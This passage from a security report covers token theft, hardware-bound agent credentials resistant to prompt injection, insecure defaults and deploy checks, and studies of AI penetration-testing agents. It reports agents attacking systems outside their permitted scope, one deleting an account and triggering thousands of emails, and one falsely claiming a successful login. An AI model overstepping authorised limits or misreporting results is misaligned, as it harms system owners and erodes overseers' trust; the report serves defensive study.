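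Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, even if the owner never notices the theft. The login tokens in Bain's activity log lasted a year, and the LiteLLM master key that leaked in May 2026 still worked in October because nobody had revoked it. If these credentials had expired after an hour, old copies would have been useless. Expiry helps less against thieves who test a credential within seconds, and an intruder who still controls the server can obtain the next token.

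Ganesan proposes a way to stop copied tokens from working on other machines. He points out that most secrets in vaults are still bearer tokens. His Agent Authenticator adapts passkeys, which let people log in with a cryptographic key stored on their device. A separate program on the agent's machine keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware, and software cannot extract these keys. The program signs the agent's login requests with the key for that service, and the service returns a short-lived token that works only with the same key.

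A person must first approve a signed list, with an expiry date, of the services the agent may use and the actions it may take. Risky actions require a new approval, for example on the person's phone. The software that runs the agent, not the model, determines which service each signature is for, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent log in to an attacker's site with a key meant for GitHub.

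Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If those credentials had been tokens tied to the developers' machines, they would have failed on the thieves' own computers. But Ganesan has not built the full system, and some services would still need older kinds of token.

Malicious code already on the machine could also ask the authenticator to sign something. Ganesan's program would refuse requests from processes it did not start, though he acknowledges that some operating systems cannot reliably identify those processes. His threat model excludes intruders with administrator rights on a developer's machine. Such an intruder could presumably act as the agent, within its approved limits, for as long as they kept control.

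### Turning authentication on by default

Microsoft says its cloud security data indicate that misconfigurations lead to more than half of successful attacks on cloud applications. Vendors can prevent some of these mistakes by changing their software's default settings. Mage AI's developers, for example, turned authentication on by default after Microsoft reported the exposed installations. Microsoft does not report how many installations were open before the change or are open now. Operators who have not upgraded may still be running the old default.

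The argument for better defaults comes mainly from studies of how exposures happen. Padilla attributes the high share of MCP servers without OAuth to the protocol's history. Its designers first planned for servers running on the user's own machine, where the operating system keeps programs apart. Web connections came later, and the usual setup command still creates a web server without a login. Padilla recommends making OAuth the default for these servers, so developers would have to turn it off deliberately. He compares this to the early years of the databases Redis and Elasticsearch, which also accepted network connections without a login by default.

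The problem is older than AI agents. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) found that missing authentication was common in web applications and that attackers were already exploiting it on a large scale. Security scanners often did not check for the flaws it identified because most of them counted as features of the software.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found signs of unauthenticated exposure in 6.8% of them after correcting for false alarms. Most of the evidence came from three settings: listening on every network interface, accepting requests from any website, and explicitly turning authentication off. A safer framework default would not override the last setting, so changing defaults would not secure every open server. If developers copied that setting from a template, the template would have to change too.

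Data from before and after a default changed would settle how much it matters, but nobody seems to have published any for these products. Wiz scanned for LiteLLM gateways twice, but the two scans can't be compared because the second apparently picked up many decoys. The best evidence still comes from comparing products such as Open WebUI and Ollama, but their users may differ as well as their defaults.

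### Checks before the application goes live

Django's `check --deploy` command looks for unsafe settings before an application goes live and warns if debug mode is on. It would have caught the mistake on the site Pipping described, where Python treated the string "False" as true, because the command evaluates the setting the same way Django does.

That works only if the command loads the live site's settings. A developer who runs it on a laptop with different environment variables may get a clean result for an exposed site. Django's documentation tells developers to run the command against the production settings file. By default, the command also treats debug mode as a warning, so an automated release process can print the warning and publish the application anyway. Teams can set an option that makes warnings stop the release.

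The command automates only part of Django's checklist. It does not check whether the administrator has a common password or whether strangers can reach the admin panel. The checklist says that cache servers often have weak authentication and should accept connections only from the application. Following that advice would have prevented the attack Pipping described, even with debug mode on. The command cannot check whether an operator has followed it, because it reads Django's settings and not the firewall's.

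Operators can avoid the problem of mismatched settings by testing the live site. They can request an address that does not exist on it and see whether Django returns a debug page or a short error. No study seems to have measured how many exposures either check prevents.

Scanning the finished bundle has better support. Demir and colleagues' crawl found working keys in bundles, where a scan of the source code may miss them. But the crawl did not test scanning as a remedy, and it showed that a scan can produce many false alarms. If every possible GitHub token blocks a release, the team will probably soon turn the scanner off.

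*Same Name, Different Server* suggests a way around this. Its scanner overstated command injection flaws by a factor of six but hardly overstated some other types. The paper recommends letting only the reliable rules block a release and automatically confirming the other rules' findings before a person sees them. For bundles, a team could block a release that contains a string in OpenAI's distinctive key format and treat 40 hexadecimal characters as a reason to investigate.

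### AI agents compared with human testers

In a penetration test, an owner allows testers to attack a system and report what they find. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many smaller agents and checks their findings before reporting them.

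The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted ARTEMIS's first ten hours. They scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty.

| Tester | Place | Findings reported | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1st | 13 | 100% | About $60 for a typical professional |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 2nd | 11 | 82% | $59 |
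| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7th | 11 | 55% | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11th | 7 | 57% | Not reported |

The paper's summary mentions ARTEMIS's second place and its price of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions. The version that came second cost about as much as a person. Eight of the ten professionals reported only valid findings. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS claimed that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

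ARTEMIS also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, a web page that gave control of Windows machines without a login. It reported minor flaws on the same page and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

Ten people and one network are too few for precise conclusions. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The scoring rewarded difficult attacks, so finding a debug page that appears after one malformed request would probably have earned few points for difficulty.

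### Finding a flaw is harder than using it

Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and with enough help it found each at least once. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) measured the difference such help makes by testing five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. With an accurate description of the flaw, agents succeeded in up to 90% of cases, but on their own they found only about half of the flaws.

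Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* covers flaws closer to those in the SRLabs case. The two security companies built ten practice sites based on real incidents and hid a code on each to prove that an attack had worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved nine. The solved challenges included an exposed database, public API documentation and a Spring Boot monitoring endpoint that returned a copy of the program's memory. One agent recognized Spring Boot from an ordinary error message and obtained the memory copy in six steps, at an expected cost of less than $1 per success.

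The agents never solved the site whose password was in a public GitHub repository, because they attacked the site and did not look elsewhere. When the researchers gave them the whole domain instead of one site, they found fewer flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In a real incident, an agent spent about an hour on three folders the investigators had given it and found nothing. A person then searched more widely and found a management page with a default password in about five minutes.

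These tests used models from 2025, so current models would very likely do better. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the best agents still solved only 19 of 30 web challenges that had no published solutions. Such misses are a bigger problem for an owner who relies on an agent to find every flaw than for an attacker, whose agent can move on to the next target.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that the share of organizations relying entirely on AI for security testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that 78% of respondents said fully automated tools had missed critical flaws. The figures come from surveys by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, and are based on respondents' opinions rather than test results.

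### False alarms and damage during testing

Two commercial AI security-testing products, Aikido and XBOW, produced few false alarms when Carettoni and Trummer tested them on two open-source web applications in the spring of 2026 (*Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*). Aikido reported 49 real flaws and two false ones, and XBOW reported 31 real flaws and one false one. Aikido paid for the study, but the researchers chose the applications at random and checked every finding by hand.

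The error rate was low partly because both products had the applications' source code and working accounts, which an outsider would lack, and partly because the researchers counted a finding as real even if it had no practical effect. The researchers disagreed with nearly a third of the severity ratings, mostly because they considered them too high. Only seven findings clearly appeared in both products' results, though a closer comparison might have matched more. A clean report from one product therefore does not mean that another would find nothing.

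*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people working with an agent. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code, running on a cheap DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Testers with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the agent got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The highest individual score, however, came from a tester working without AI.

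Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings from the AI-assisted group, and the paper's totals imply that they rejected about 19% of those from the other group. Some of the rejected findings were duplicates rather than false alarms. The groups differed more in the number of findings experts had to check, with 411 from the AI-assisted group and 139 from the other.

The same agent working alone found 22 valid flaws, more than people found on average with its help, but it did not get into the internal network. It kept working on one application. One tester's agent had also stalled on that application until the tester told it to return to another, which provided a way in.

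The AI-assisted testers also attacked more systems that they had no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of those without AI. In one case, an agent listed a forbidden network among several options, the tester selected it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits with network controls instead of instructions or human supervision. Lin and colleagues had someone watch every session and saw no agent leave the permitted area, so close supervision may work too, though it removes some of the savings.

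An agent can also do harm inside the permitted area. XBOW deleted the account it was using in one application, turned off the login method and triggered more than 4,800 emails. Testing a separate copy of the application protects the live one, but the copy may have different environment variables, and the debug setting is among the most likely to differ.
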